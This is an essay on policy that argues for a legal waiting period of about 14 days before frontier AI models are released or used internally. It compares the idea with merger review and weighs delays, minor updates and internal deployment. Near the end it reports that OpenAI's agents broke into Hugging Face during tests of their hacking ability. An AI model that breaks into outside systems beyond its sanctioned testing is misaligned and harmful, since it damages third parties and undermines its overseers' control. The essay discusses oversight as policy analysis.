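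Anthropic has voluntarily started a shorter waiting period. After training each model that advances the frontier, it will wait 14 days before using the model for research on making later models more capable. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, adds that the company has delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to secure its weights and improve its alignment work. Amodei said no security incident prompted the delay.

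The 14-day wait restricts only one use of a model, so the company can keep testing it or using it for other work. Lifland's group, the AI Futures Project, estimates that maintaining the wait would postpone the full automation of AI research by a median of about 2 weeks, and the automation of nearly all office work by about 4 weeks. The proposed wait of 60 to 90 days would postpone the first by about 2 months and the second by 3.5 to 5 months, on the generous assumption that it began in January 2027 and covered every incremental improvement. The group expects the six-week training delay to slow progress by only 2 or 3 days, because research continues in the meantime.

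These figures are medians of very wide ranges, and the forecasting model behind them depends heavily on how fast AI will speed up its own development. The comparison between the measures seems more reliable than the figures themselves. A wait that applies to each new AI model can add up, since each model helps to build the next, while postponing a single training run delays progress less than it appears to.

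A voluntary wait lasts only as long as the company wants it to. Earlier in 2026, Anthropic removed a promise to pause training if its models' abilities got ahead of its safety controls, Firstpost reported. After security incidents in the summer, it paused some work, then resumed most of it under new safeguards, according to Axios. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune (2026) in September that the industry needs "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier" instead of ad hoc decisions. A fixed 14-day wait is more predictable than the summer's pauses, and the embedded evaluators may be able to verify it, but no other company has to do the same. The accord that six AI firms signed with President Trump in September covers internal controls, audits and board oversight, but it is also voluntary (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*).

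### A short wait with automatic clearance

A law modelled on HSR could require a developer to send an authority its risk assessment and test results, then wait 14 days before releasing a model. If the authority did nothing in that time, the developer could go ahead. The authority could extend the wait once, for a fixed time and with written reasons, and would need a court order to delay the release further. It could still act after release if the model turned out to be dangerous.

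The main advantage of a waiting period is that officials would see the evidence while they could still act on it. Ziosi and colleagues expect that many governments will want confidence in a model's safety testing before they allow its deployment. Automatic clearance at the end of the period would keep a slow office from blocking every release. Developers might also do better assessments if they knew an outsider would read them before release. The workload need not be large, since so few companies train frontier models.

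The obvious objection to waiting periods is the delay. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Two weeks is about a sixth of a three-month lead. If every American developer has to wait, their order stays the same, but a start-up with one product loses its only new income for two weeks while a large company keeps selling its previous model. When Amodei called for mandatory testing in June, Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted that critics would accuse Anthropic of trying to lock in its dominance.

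Waiting periods are harder to apply to foreign competitors. A state can make a foreign company wait before selling access to customers in the state, but it can't realistically stop a developer abroad from posting weights online or see how a foreign laboratory uses its own models. Amodei rejects a full pause partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. Lifland replies that reducing the risk to a very low level would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead over China, so international coordination is probably necessary. Neither position is a strong objection to a 14-day wait, but the dispute matters much more for waits of several months.

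I think the most serious objection is the lack of expertise. The antitrust agencies can clear most mergers quickly because they have decades of cases for comparison. No office has that experience with frontier models, and Lifland expects contested judgement calls however the law is written, given the state of risk assessment. An office that can't judge a risk assessment will let the 14 days run out, and the developer may then tell customers that the state raised no objection. HSR partly addresses this by making clear that an expired waiting period doesn't make a merger legal. An AI law should do the same, and require the authority to publish how many notices it examined.

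AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) argues that mandatory transparency is the right starting point because AI changes faster than prescriptive rules can follow. A waiting period doesn't prescribe how to make a model safe, so it would become outdated more slowly than a list of required tests. But it depends on a definition of which models have to wait, and that definition could become outdated.

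### A minor update to a released model

Suppose a developer discovers that its hosted model sometimes gives the wrong dose for a common drug. It retrains the model briefly and has a corrected version the next day. A 14-day wait would keep the faulty version in use for two more weeks or force the company to withdraw the model. Developers that update their products weekly would always have two notices pending, and nearly all of their notices would be trivial.

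A wait should therefore apply only to large changes, such as the "substantially modified" models that need a new public report in the three states. But a vague standard can create the same problem as small mergers and staggered layoffs. If the rule treats a gain of 10 points on a hacking test as substantial, and four monthly updates add 3 points each, no update would trigger a wait, even though the model has gained 12 points since its last review.

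Small updates should be counted together. The developer should compare each update with the last version the authority reviewed and give notice once the combined changes are substantial. Giving the model a new ability to act, such as control of a customer's computer, should count as a substantial change even if the weights stay the same. Urgent safety fixes should go out at once, with a short notice afterwards, much as an employer hit by a flood may give notice after the layoffs.

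### A strong model used only inside the company

If the waiting period starts with a release, a developer can avoid it by using its best model only internally. This may be more dangerous than a release, because the company can run thousands of copies on its own systems, where customers and journalists never see what they do. To cover internal use, a law would need a different trigger, such as the first time the developer uses the model outside a test environment or for capabilities research.

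Amodei's proposal takes the second approach. It fits the problem well because it targets the use that could speed up AI development and doesn't restrict security work. But the boundary will be hard to enforce, because a model that writes faster training code helps both safety and capabilities researchers, and an engineer can call almost any project safety work. An antitrust official can check whether a merger has closed by looking at who owns the shares, but checking how a company uses a model internally would require access to its computing records. The embedded evaluators could have that access, and without them or something similar, I wouldn't expect a legal waiting period on internal use to have much effect.

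A waiting period also can't protect anyone from the testing that happens during it. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face while the company was measuring their hacking ability, which is what a developer would be doing in the 14 days before wider use. A short notice before the first dangerous test, describing how the developer will contain the model, would give officials more protection than complete test results two weeks before wider use.
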